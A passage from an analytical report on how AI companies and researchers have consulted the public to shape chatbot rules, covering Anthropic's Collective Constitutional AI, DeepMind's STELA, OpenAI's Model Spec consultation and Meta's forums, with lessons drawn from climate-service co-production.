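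CIP called the experiment a success and was more excited about the process than about the model. The experiment showed that public statements can be used to train a model, but nobody asked participants whether the resulting model did what they wanted.

### Discussions with underrepresented groups

Researchers at Google DeepMind, another AI company, took nearly the opposite approach. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) set out to learn in depth what people from historically marginalized groups wanted from chatbots. They recruited 44 people in the United States and held eight online discussions, two each with women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Each discussion lasted 90 minutes, and participants received $150 for the whole study.

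The participants discussed specific conversations instead of abstract rules. Experts on hate speech listed common themes for each group, and the researchers used these themes to generate chatbot conversations that were questionable but not blatantly offensive. In one, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about scholarships, and the chatbot says that the user no longer counts as underprivileged because they have worked in industry for five years. One participant objected that this answer could discourage someone from applying. Another wanted the chatbot to say that it could not judge and to suggest where to get help.

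In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, participants could write rules but not discuss them, and a vote against a rule came with no explanation. Participants in DeepMind's *STELA* could discuss their views and give reasons, which the researchers kept alongside the rules, but they could not write the rules. Two researchers took notes and turned the comments into 38 rules, and outside experts then checked whether the wording was faithful to what people had said.

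Bergman and colleagues compared the result with rules that developers had published for three chatbots. Some rules belonged to more than one category, and the figures below are shares of all the classifications:

| Kind of rule | *STELA* | Anthropic's Claude | DeepMind's Sparrow | Meta's Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Be helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
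| Be humble about what it knows | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Be factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Avoid harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |

The share of rules about harm is low partly because the researchers left out the most toxic conversations to protect participants, who therefore had less reason to ask for such rules.

The emphasis on impartiality is less likely to be an accident of method, because two different processes produced it. The 1,002 people who voted on Polis and the 44 who took part in discussions were selected differently and given different tasks. Both processes produced rules that stressed impartiality and facts more than Anthropic's constitution did.

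Bergman and colleagues also had the rules reviewed for consistency with the law and human rights and found some tensions. They left this feedback out of the published rules so that the rules would reflect what participants wanted. But they argue that experts should sometimes overrule the public, which would add another decision between a person's view and the model.

The researchers did not train a model on the rules, so the study offers no evidence about delivery. It does offer better evidence than Anthropic's about speaking and recording.

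### Later training experiments

Two experiments from 2026 address weaknesses in the earlier work. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve people's reasons while using software to process far more statements than a few researchers could read. A common way to train a chatbot is to show people two responses and record which they prefer. Earlier researchers had used a language model to infer principles from those choices. Bell and colleagues added the reasons people had written for their choices and other people's general statements about how AI should behave.

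One of their examples shows why reasons matter. A user writes a sentence with two nonsense words. One response asks the user to rephrase it in English, and the other politely asks what the two words mean. The person who preferred the second response thought the first was snarky and dismissive. But the second is also longer, so a model given only the choice might learn that people want more detail.

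Bell and colleagues used a language model to turn such comments into short principles, group similar ones, summarize each group and select ten to form a constitution. They then showed 51 people this constitution and one that the older method had produced from choices alone. Forty-one preferred the new one for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States.

But when 50 other people rated principles from the two constitutions one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either set, and they rated the older method's principles higher on fairness. So people may judge a whole constitution differently from its individual principles. This matters for Anthropic's experiment because participants voted only on single statements, not on the whole document.

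The researchers trained a small model on each constitution. The two models scored almost the same on MMLU and BBQ, two of the tests that Huang and colleagues had used. But on 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, the researchers judged that 11% of the new model's responses contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% of the other's. Although they rated the responses themselves, the large gap suggests that standard tests can miss differences in behavior that matter to people, so Anthropic's two models may behave more differently than their similar scores imply.

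Bell and colleagues say their method produces only a candidate constitution. The software scores principles without showing them to the people whose statements they are based on, and the researchers say developers should check the result with those people before using it.

Companies often train models on the preferences of whoever signs up to rate responses. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) instead drew a panel of 145 raters by lottery, as some citizens' assemblies do, with quotas for seven traits such as age, religion and education. They trained one set of models on the panel's ratings alone. They trained another set on everyone's ratings, weighting each person's ratings by their chance of selection for the panel. Someone with a 60% chance would count 12 times as much as someone with a 5% chance.

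They then had an automated judge compare the models' responses using the 75 principles from Anthropic's experiment. The models trained on the panel ranked highest, and those trained on weighted ratings did better than those trained on unweighted ones. The differences grew with model size. This is closer to a measure of adherence than anything Huang and colleagues had, though it relies on software to interpret the public's principles.

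It is a little puzzling that the panel did better than the weighted ratings, because Sana and colleagues prove that training on the weighted ratings has the same objective as an average over all the panels the lottery could have drawn. If a better balance of raters explained the panel's whole advantage, the weighted ratings should have done about as well. The extra advantage may come from the luck of the one panel they drew or from training on less data, so the gain from weighting is better evidence that balance itself helps.

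The raters were also not all American. Sana and colleagues filled quotas based on the US population from an international pool, so a Protestant from another country could take the place of an American Protestant without necessarily sharing Americans' views about chatbots.

*Apertus* (2025) describes a family of Swiss language models that, unlike the models above, were finished products and openly released. The developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter, surveyed 163 Swiss residents about it, and used it to train the models' behavior. This was consultation rather than co-production, because the residents were reacting to a text that others had written. The survey could show whether they accepted the charter, but not what they would have put in it.

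## Company records of public consultation on model behavior

Apart from the Swiss models, the models in these experiments were built for research, and few people used them. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in the spring of 2026. To find out whether the public has influenced a product of that size, outsiders depend mostly on the company's own blog posts, release notes and successive versions of its behavior specification. OpenAI has published more of this material than its competitors, particularly about its 2025 consultation on the Model Spec.

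### Lessons from ten grants

In 2023 OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to teams that would test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and ten received grants. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) lists what the ten teams learned.

Many of the teams found that people's views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. A company that asks only once may therefore base its rules on views that people hold only briefly. OpenAI concluded that a consultation should either go deep enough to reach people's more settled values or happen often enough to detect changes in their views. It gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how many people had changed their minds and how many had found the question confusing and answered it differently the second time.

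Most teams also struggled to recruit people with poor internet access. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to approve of how AI models behaved in general. A survey of online volunteers will therefore probably overstate public approval of a company's existing rules.

A team from Rappler, a news organization in the Philippines, held discussion groups there and found that speech recognition software struggled with Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. Someone could attend and speak but still be missing from the record because the software had garbled what she said.

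Another team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines for chatbots that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported, even on vaccines. But in every session, a few people felt strongly that it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them each time. A third team let people spread voting tokens over many statements to show how much they cared about each. Participants in that project thought such methods were fairer and more democratic.

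OpenAI then set up a team to collect public input and build it into its models. By February 2025 the company was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that early results had directly informed some changes, but that the pilots did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

### Ranking answers instead of rules

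The larger consultation followed in August 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and others lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants could explain their views in their own language but had to be able to read English, a requirement that alone would have excluded most people in Mexico or Japan.

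OpenAI showed participants prompts, which are requests that a user might make of a chatbot, with four possible answers to each. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the ranking. OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Model Spec. In one prompt, a user asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. In another, a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued.

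This design has an advantage over the votes on short statements that Huang and colleagues used, because a ranking shows what people who agree on fairness think the chatbot should tell that manager. But OpenAI chose every prompt. *CoVal*, a later study of the same data by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), reports that the prompts covered 12 sections of the Model Spec that people might consider subjective, such as fairness, empathy, erotica and political manipulation. A participant who mainly worried about how long ChatGPT remembers a conversation would probably have found no prompt about it.

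Participants also rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. Nobody else saw the added criteria, so only the person who wrote each one rated it. The ratings therefore don't show whether other participants would have supported it.

After Hitzig and colleagues removed unusable material, 986 prompts remained, each with about 17 participants. That is enough to spot an answer nearly everyone dislikes, but far too few to compare countries on a single prompt, since about six participants would typically live in the United States and the other 11 would be spread across 18 countries.

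### What 80% agreement means

OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the same answers according to the document. OpenAI calls this setup the Model Spec Ranker. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

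The 80% figure comes from comparing two sets of rankings, and how impressive it is depends on the answers people had to choose from. It does not mean that the public approved four-fifths of the Model Spec, because participants never approved or rejected a rule.

Four answers make six pairs. Suppose OpenAI counted how many pairs the participant and the ranker put in the same order. Ordering every pair at random would give 50% agreement on average. But if one of the four answers is so poor that everyone puts it last, the three pairs that include it will always match. If the other three pairs are ordered at random, 1.5 of them will match on average, for a total of 4.5 out of 6, or 75%. So a figure of 80% could come from broad agreement on hard questions, or mostly from agreement about which answers were bad. Reporting the figure separately for the pairs that divided participants would show which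 explanation is correct.

It also matters whether the ranker agreed with individuals or with an average of them. In a follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues used the participants' criteria to score new answers. The answer with the higher score was the one an individual preferred a little over 60% of the time, but the scores matched the crowd's average order for about 75% of pairs. The averages smoothed over a good deal of disagreement. (The new answers were all versions of one popular answer, which made them hard to tell apart, so neither number is directly comparable with the 80%.)

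A more basic problem is that the ranker had already learned from human preference data before OpenAI showed it the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably affected how the ranker interpreted the document. The ranker may also have agreed with people partly because of that earlier training, rather than because of the Model Spec. OpenAI could have tested this by having the same model rank the answers without the document. If agreement had stayed near 80%, we could learn little about the Model Spec from that figure.

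### From disagreements to proposed rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the text. In the first, which was fully automated, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the cases where participants and the ranker disagreed, and proposed new wording. The ranker then ranked the answers again under the new wording, and OpenAI kept the proposals that raised agreement.

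In the second, a researcher read the participants' preferences and wrote the proposals. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or were unrelated to it.

The researcher noticed things the software missed, inferring in one conversation that participants would want the model to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But nobody can read a million people's explanations this way, and OpenAI wants to consult many more people than it did in 2025. The automated method, however, evaluates every proposal using the ranker's interpretation of the Model Spec, so a different ranker might favor different rules.

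Summarizing the participants' wishes also loses some of them. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted an answer without religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the practice's place in Islam. Hitzig and colleagues condensed the criteria for each prompt into a short list, usually of four that did not conflict. The list for this prompt asks for a neutral tone, evidence, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but does not mention religion.

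OpenAI did not check its final proposals with the participants, and says its interpretation may not perfectly match what they meant. It notes that the only way to be sure would be to ask them about the proposed change and its effects on the model. This was evidently feasible, because 685 of them returned for the follow-up study. They ranked more answers but, as far as the published account shows, never saw the rules that OpenAI had drawn from their first rankings.

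### Internal review

OpenAI's internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the rankings could not reveal. For example, they considered whether a permissive rule would allow someone to manipulate people on a mass scale, and whether the model could reliably infer what a user intended.

OpenAI says that proposals higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy are less likely to succeed. The hierarchy now has five levels. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation. Only OpenAI can change system rules, for example to suit a user's age. Developers and users can override developer and user rules, and even a hint, such as a request to talk like a pirate, can override guidelines.

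It is reasonable to be slow to relax a root rule against helping people make biological weapons in response to a survey of 1,000 people. But this policy gives the public the most influence over the rules that users can already change themselves. A user who finds ChatGPT too formal can ask it to relax, but can get a root rule changed only by persuading OpenAI.

### What OpenAI adopted and declined

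OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications, where participants wanted what OpenAI already intended but had worded unclearly in the Model Spec, and changes of principle, where they wanted something else. It adopted some, postponed some and rejected others, and reported that two areas stood out among those it did not adopt. Two secondary accounts, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), identify these areas as tailored political content and erotica for adults. OpenAI's discussion of the study's limits supports this identification, since its examples of questions participants judged without considering the wider risks are erotica and targeted political persuasion.

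| What participants favored | OpenAI's response in August 2025 | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic | Adopted as clearer wording | In the Model Spec by October 2025 |
| More political content tailored to particular people | Declined | Still prohibited in October 2025, with the related red line unchanged in October 2026 |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed | Announced in October 2025, shelved in March 2026 |

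According to OwnYourAI, the text before the adopted change allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text allows content for an "unspecified or broad audience" and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party. It appears in the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on October 27. The section is root-level, so the public can affect the text even at the top of the hierarchy, at least where OpenAI believes the text already meant what the public wanted.

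In its notes on the revision of September 12, 2025, OpenAI credits the consultation with "several other improvements" but does not list them. The October text also includes an example in which the model should agree to write a paragraph criticizing conversion therapy, a discredited attempt to change people's sexual orientation. The example fits the disagreement over pseudoscience, but OpenAI does not say where it came from.

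A clarification may not change the answers people receive. If ChatGPT was already writing speeches for every candidate, the new sentence only described what the model did, and users noticed no difference. The sentence could have made a large difference once OpenAI trained models on it if ChatGPT had been refusing to write speeches for some candidates. In its account of the consultation, OpenAI does not compare the model's answers before and after the change.

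### Tailored political content

An example in the OpenAI document shows why participants and the company could reasonably disagree. A 41-year-old father of two daughters plans to vote for a certain candidate and asks the chatbot to change his mind. The Model Spec allows the chatbot to give him information relevant to his interests, along with general arguments for the other candidate. The chatbot may not tailor an argument to persuade him in particular, because a campaign could then get one for any voter by pretending to be that voter.

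Someone ranking answers to this request might well prefer the tailored one, because the man asked for it and nothing in the conversation suggests that it would harm anyone. The danger arises only when a campaign sends 100,000 such requests. OpenAI's refusal is therefore based on a risk that participants had no chance to consider.

It is still unclear whether OpenAI was right to refuse. A forecaster who withholds a forecast should be able to show that it would not help. Likewise, OpenAI could support its decision by measuring how much more persuasive tailored messages are than general ones. The consultation report describes the risk but does not estimate it. OpenAI could also have explained the risk to participants and asked them again. Some would presumably have changed their minds, and OpenAI would have found it harder to dismiss the views of the rest.

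The request had made little progress by the revision of October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz compared that version with the previous one and found the red-line principles unchanged. In the 2025 text, these included a promise not to let anyone use the models for targeted or scaled manipulation. The detailed rule on political content could have changed even if the promise did not, but a reversal seems unlikely. OpenAI's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, refers to adjusted defaults and mentions neither political content nor erotica.

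### The adult mode

Many users and developers asked OpenAI for a "grown-up mode" after the first Model Spec came out in May 2024, and the company said it was exploring how to provide one. When a large share of participants in the consultation later supported the idea too, OpenAI still did not reject erotica on principle, but replied that it needed more research and product work to offer it responsibly.

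Less than two months later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported how Altman defended the decision against critics. In the Model Spec published that month, OpenAI still instructed models not to write erotica outside contexts such as art, science and history, and said it was exploring the adult mode.

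OpenAI delayed the feature twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes this to opposition inside and around the company. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) cites growing concern about risks to society and to OpenAI's reputation. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI also had trouble removing references to bestiality and incest during testing.

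The technical trouble supports OpenAI's original reply, since the safeguards were not ready. But participants in the consultation would not have guessed some of the other reasons. According to Axios, Altman had announced the feature amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, and the company dropped it while turning to business customers and, by all signs, preparing to go public. One analyst told Axios to look at the retreat first as "simply a pure business decision". The adult mode still had no release date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and OpenAI's model release notes up to November 24 do not announce one.

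Participants had asked for the feature, so its release would have looked like a success for public consultation even if the consultation had made no difference. Users had been asking for it since 2024, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to provide it. Olken could compare villages that voted with villages that did not, but no similar comparison exists for OpenAI.

### Public input into released Claude models

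Anthropic's 2023 experiment with the public, Collective Constitutional AI, produced 75 principles, and the company has identified one that it used in a released model. In the Claude 3 model card, the technical document released with those models in March 2024, Anthropic reported adding a principle from the experiment to encourage respect for disability rights.

This consultation demonstrably contributed to a product, which few have done, but the contribution was small. Anthropic chose which principle to use, and hardly anyone would oppose the one it chose. Anthropic may also have made Claude more impartial and factual, in line with the public's constitution, but it did not credit the public with that in the model card. Claude 3 showed less social bias than earlier Claude models on BBQ, the test that Huang and colleagues had used, but too much else had changed for anyone to attribute the improvement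 to one principle.

The principle also did not last long as a separate item, since the January 2026 constitution has no such list. According to its acknowledgments, Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, was the primary author, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, contributed text, direction or comments. Many other employees gave feedback, as did the outside experts and Claude models. Anthropic does not describe any public survey or vote as part of the drafting.

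A single main author can make a document more coherent than 75 rules merged from hundreds of suggestions, and coherence may well matter when a model learns from the text. But of the companies' two approaches, Anthropic's gives ordinary users fewer ways to contribute. Its later dialogues with religious and philosophical groups extended participation to people the company invited for their expertise or tradition.

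### Meta's forums

Meta, which makes the Llama models, has tried something closer to a citizens' assembly. In October 2023 it held a forum on chatbots with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which published the results in *Meta Community Forum* (2024). The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They answered the same survey before and after reading balanced briefing material, discussing proposals in small groups and questioning experts.

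Unlike OpenAI's rankings, discussion of this kind lets people hear about risks before they answer. Most participants in each country thought that a chatbot should be allowed to use a person's past conversations to improve the chatbot's answers, as long as the person knew about it. They took a similar view of chatbots that seem human. Such conditions would be hard to learn from a ranking of four responses.

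The forum's weakness is that Stanford's analysis covers how opinions changed but not whether the results affected Meta's products. If a Meta chatbot now tells users that it remembers their conversations, that may be because of the forum or because a privacy lawyer asked for it.

### Inside the companies

To learn why so little of this input can be traced to a decision, researchers would have to interview the people who handle it, as Porter and Dessai did at the Met Office. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 12 such interviews, with people in industry and experts on the subject. The interviewees saw public participation as a way to make AI that benefits society, but described it as expensive, scattered among separate teams within a company, and hard to apply to a general-purpose system with no clear setting or set of users. Some worried about exploiting the people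 who took part. Companies also had no incentive to be open about what they were doing.

Groves and colleagues concluded that participation in these companies was piecemeal, gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect. Their twelve interviews are too few to show how common this was across the industry. The interviews also took place before OpenAI and Anthropic reported the results of any consultation. OpenAI has since become more open than the interviews would suggest. It published its data, named the limits of its methods and admitted to turning down popular requests. The finding about power still applies, because nobody who took part in OpenAI's consultation, Anthropic's experiment or Meta's forum could make the company do anything.

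### What outsiders could check

A company's records are good evidence of its procedure. There is little reason to doubt that about 1,000 people ranked answers for OpenAI or that reviewers considered the results. Admissions such as the one about unchecked proposals are more credible because they are unflattering. The records are weaker evidence of whether the company interpreted people's views fairly, because the team that wrote the account also chose the prompts, built the ranker and drafted the rules.

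Outsiders can already check part of this because OpenAI released the participants' responses. A researcher could repeat the rankings with another company's model, or see whether the overall agreement is lower in Kenya than in the United States and whether the requests OpenAI declined had more support than those it adopted.

Checking whether a company's models reflect the changes it made after public consultation requires access to the right models. Hitzig and colleagues graded five models from the GPT-5 family against the participants' criteria, and the models generally met about two of the four criteria on a prompt's short list. That is not necessarily a bad result, since some criteria reflect the quirks of 17 people, and the researchers warn that a higher score is not always better. But they did not set out to test whether the changes to the Model Spec had brought the models closer to what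 participants wanted. That test would require giving the same political prompts to a model from before September 2025 and a later one, and other differences between the two would still complicate the comparison. The older models are also getting harder to access. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, although it left developers' access unchanged at the time.

Outsiders can't answer some questions about public input without the company's cooperation. OpenAI says that many changes to the Model Spec since 2024 came from public feedback, through forms, published criticism and organized consultations. The public changelog shows that a sentence changed, but usually not whether a member of the public, an employee or a lawyer prompted the change. Outsiders also can't see which proposals were rejected in internal review or who opposed them. An independent auditor with access to those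 discussions could report on them without publishing every detail.

With little effort, OpenAI could make it much easier to distinguish its own influence on the outcome from the public's. Before reading the responses to its next consultation, it could give an outside group its planned revision of the Model Spec. Once the new version was published, the group could compare it with the planned one and ask participants whether the differences were the ones they had wanted.

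## How far the climate findings carry over to AI specification

No published study appears to compare public input into climate services with public input into AI behavior. The nearest work is about AI in climate services. *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* (Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues, 2026) describes these services as still largely "supply push", meaning that providers make products before users ask for them. It also warns that relying heavily on AI-generated advice can create a false impression of co-production. It does not address how an AI company should consult the public.

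Evaluations of climate services therefore bear on AI behavior specifications only by analogy, and the analogy is only as good as the mechanism the two share. Workshop minutes and summaries of survey comments can lose people's meaning in the same way, so experience with one is some guide to the other. Findings about broken rain gauges don't carry over, because AI has no equivalent problem.

Each of the four predictions below rests on a mechanism that could operate in both fields. All four predict failures, because researchers have explained failures better than successes. That doesn't mean co-production usually fails. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, judges that inclusive co-production has helped climate services influence decisions in Africa, although it supports this with selected examples. Because the predictions came after the AI results they are meant to explain,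 their fit with those results is unsurprising, and only future consultations can properly test them.

### Entry filters exclude people whom quotas appear to include

An organizer can fill quotas for age and income and still recruit people who are unusual for their group. Requirements such as reading English, having a free evening or belonging to an online survey panel exclude some people in each group, and filled quotas don't show this.

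Suppose a company asks the public whether its chatbot should always offer to connect customers to a human. Half of the population is under 50, and 30% of that group supports the rule. The other half is older, and 80% of that group supports it, so overall support is 55%. But older people respond to the invitation to take part at a third of the younger group's rate, so 400 participants include 300 younger people and only 100 older ones. If the participants are typical of their age groups, 90 younger and 80 older people support the rule, which is 170 out of 400, or 42.5%.

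A statistician can correct this by counting each older participant three times, which restores the figure to 55%. The correction works only if the older people who responded are typical of their age group. People who answer online surveys tend to be comfortable with computers and may see less need for a human being. If only 50% of the older participants support the rule, the corrected figure is 40%. Even with a sample balanced by age, the company would then conclude that most people oppose the rule, when in fact 55% support it.

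Support among older participants would fall to 50% only if older opponents of the rule were four times as likely to respond as older supporters. That is a big difference, but a smaller one could also mislead the company. If opponents were only twice as likely to respond, the corrected figure would be about 48%, still below half.

Anthropic and OpenAI both used filters of this kind. Anthropic required participants to have recently talked and read about AI, and OpenAI required them to read English. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that traits outside recruitment quotas affect people's answers. The study tested AI-assisted ways of consulting people and recruited 746 participants from an online panel, with quotas to match Americans' age, gender, race and politics. Participants who used AI more or viewed it more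 favorably were more satisfied with every process in the study. OpenAI's grant teams had seen a similar pattern among people recruited online, and quotas that match the census do not correct for it.

None of these studies included the people the filters kept out. To test the prediction, an organizer could invite a random sample by post, pay participants, offer help and translation, and screen nobody. The prediction would be wrong, and the filters harmless, if people who would have failed the usual filters gave the same answers about model behavior as people of the same age and income who would have passed.

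### Influence passes to whoever chooses the prompts and edits the statements

Participants can choose only among the options they see, and an editor then decides what their choices mean. In Indonesia, the whole village could vote on proposed projects, but the list still came from earlier meetings. In AI, Anthropic's researchers wrote the first statements that people voted on, and OpenAI selected every prompt. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites research which found that most participation in AI comes after developers have made the core design decisions.

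Even procedural choices that seem neutral can matter. Before recruiting people, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 simulated discussions in which AI representatives of invented people divided a budget among four priorities, and another AI wrote the final version. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what each person wanted. For example, if someone wanted a split of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the group chose 25% for each, a fifth of the money would go to different priorities than that person wanted, so the match would be 80%.

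Representatives got closer to their person's wishes if they spoke later in the discussion or had instructions to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact figures. Those that ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the four other models. An organizer who sets the speaking order and picks the models can therefore change the result without changing anyone's opinion. The people represented were fictional, and with thousands of discussions even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows what could shift influence, but not how much it would do so in a real consultation.

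Whoever keeps the record also has influence. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied 22 documents about American public agencies' use of AI. One agency, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a program that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county reported that it had made community engagement a priority and held six meetings about the project. But the outside stakeholders in its records were caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. The families do not appear as participants in any of the documents.

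Pandey and Saxena call this pattern the legibility trap, in which institutions record the input that fits their categories and lose the objections that would constrain them most, such as a demand not to use the system at all. Officials may have heard and considered objections privately that the documents don't show, so the study is better evidence about records than about decisions. Still, OpenAI's rankings had a similar limit in the objections they could record. A participant who thought that teenagers should not have access to a chatbot could not express that by ranking four answers.

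Participants can also supply the cases themselves. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), 12 people who used chatbots for research kept diaries of responses that did not fit the situation, then discussed them in workshops. They mostly described unexpected answers, failed tasks and social missteps rather than abstract ethical violations. An organizer who picked only ethically charged prompts would probably have missed much of this. The diaries gave participants more control over the agenda, but the researchers recruited the participants through their own academic contacts, so this method does not solve the problem of entry filters.

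A company could test the prediction by splitting its participants at random between two independent teams. Each team would write its own prompts and draft its own rules. If both produced similar rules, the choice of organizer would matter little.

### Companies mostly adopt requests that fit their plans

A request that matches existing work already has staff and money behind it, while any other request has to take them from other work. Climate scientists ran into this problem when officials welcomed findings that supported their plans and resisted findings that did not.

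OpenAI's reviewers considered the public's preferences alongside product changes already under way. The company's writing process also favors requests that fit its plans, because OpenAI usually aims to describe behavior zero to three months ahead of what its models do now. A popular request that needs a year of research has no obvious place in a document with that time frame. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which reviews eight participatory projects including Anthropic's experiment, also observes that organizations can adopt input selectively and keep control of the agenda.

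The known outcomes fit the prediction. OpenAI adopted a clarification of what it already intended, postponed erotica and declined to allow more tailored political content. But three cases are too few to show how often it adopts each kind of suggestion.

Requests may also fit the company's plans for the innocent reason that staff and the public notice the same faults, in which case the fit is a sign that the plans were good. To separate the explanations, an outside group could sort the proposals by whether they matched the company's plans before the company reviewed them. If the company then adopted eight of ten proposals that matched and six of 30 that did not, the result would support the prediction, unless the unplanned proposals also had much less public support. If planned and unplanned proposals with similar support were adopted at the same rate, the prediction would be wrong.

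### Organizers report success as agreement or satisfaction

Climate projects often settled for a questionnaire, which is cheap and which an organizer can hand out on the last day. Finding out whether a consultation changed an AI model takes longer, because somebody has to wait for the model and test it. OpenAI's best-known figure, the 80% agreement between participants and its Model Spec Ranker, doesn't measure whether the consultation changed a model.

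Anthis and colleagues also relied on ratings. Each of their 746 participants tried three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an AI representative interviewed them and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. On a ten-point scale, average satisfaction was 7.6 for joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 for being represented and 6.1 for the single AI.

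The researchers report that, on one of their three measures of satisfaction, representatives closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and joining in person. By the same calculation, representatives closed about 58% of the gap when participants compared the processes directly, and about 40% when they rated them during the discussions. For fairness, the figure was 82%. These figures don't measure whether the resulting budgets were any better, and the researchers say their simple task made changes in the group's decisions hard to identify.

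Agreement is also easy to get if the question is vague. In an earlier simulation, the researchers had AI representatives write general policies about groups of AI agents. In all 1,000 discussions, the representatives agreed as soon as the discussion could end. The researchers switched to budgets because dividing a fixed sum forces people to give something up.

Some evidence from AI counts against this prediction. Huang and colleagues tested their models for bias and ability, and OpenAI disclosed that it had declined popular requests. The prediction would fail if the main reported result of most future consultations were how far the released model had moved toward what participants wanted.

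### Differences between the fields

AI companies have some advantages that weather offices lack, and some problems too. The table lists the main differences and the predictions they affect.

| Difference | Weakens | Strengthens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies can recruit random samples in many languages | Entry filters | |
| They can personalize answers | Fit with plans, on matters of taste | Satisfaction as success |
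| They can retrain models quickly | Fit with plans, satisfaction as success | |
| One default serves millions of people | | Organizers' influence, fit with plans |
| Users share no locality | | Entry filters, satisfaction as success |
| Public preferences may conflict with safety | | Fit with plans |

A company with a large budget can draw addresses at random and translate its questions into dozens of languages. This would remove several filters on who takes part, though the company can't oblige anyone to reply. A company that can take these steps may also choose not to. OpenAI, for example, required English.

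Whoever runs a worldwide consultation also has to decide whom it should represent, such as the product's users, all adults or everyone the product affects. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that the public should decide how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a council advised by experts, but someone would still have to choose that council.

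A single default affects many people, so whoever picks the prompts has more influence than the organizer of a village meeting. The company also has more reason to be cautious about changes it did not plan.

Personalization avoids some of these disputes. One user can have a formal chatbot and another a chatty one, so they don't have to agree on tone. But personalization doesn't help when other people would bear the harm, as with political manipulation.

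Personalization may also change what people want. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, present a mathematical model of an assistant that pulls its user toward the values it has learned from that user. If we leave out chance and the influence of friends, the user's values V change in each period by

α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Here M is the assistant's picture of the user's values, E is the set of values that would suit the user's present circumstances, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and w is how quickly the user learns from experience. Suppose M and the user's values, V, both start at 0, and circumstances change so that E becomes 1. If the assistant never updates M, and α and w are equal, V gets stuck at 0.5, where the two pulls cancel out. If the assistant keeps updating M, V eventually reaches 1, but takes longer than it would without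 an assistant.

These are equations, not observations of people. But if something similar happens with users, they may come to prefer what their assistant already does. Their agreement with a behavior specification could then rise even if the specification hasn't improved.

Quick retraining makes it easier to act on unplanned requests. It also removes an excuse for measuring only satisfaction, because a company can compare two models, as Anthropic did. A forecaster has to wait for the next rainy season. But frequent changes make long consultations harder. A group that began studying the Model Spec in July 2026 and reported in December would have commented on a version that OpenAI had since revised twice.

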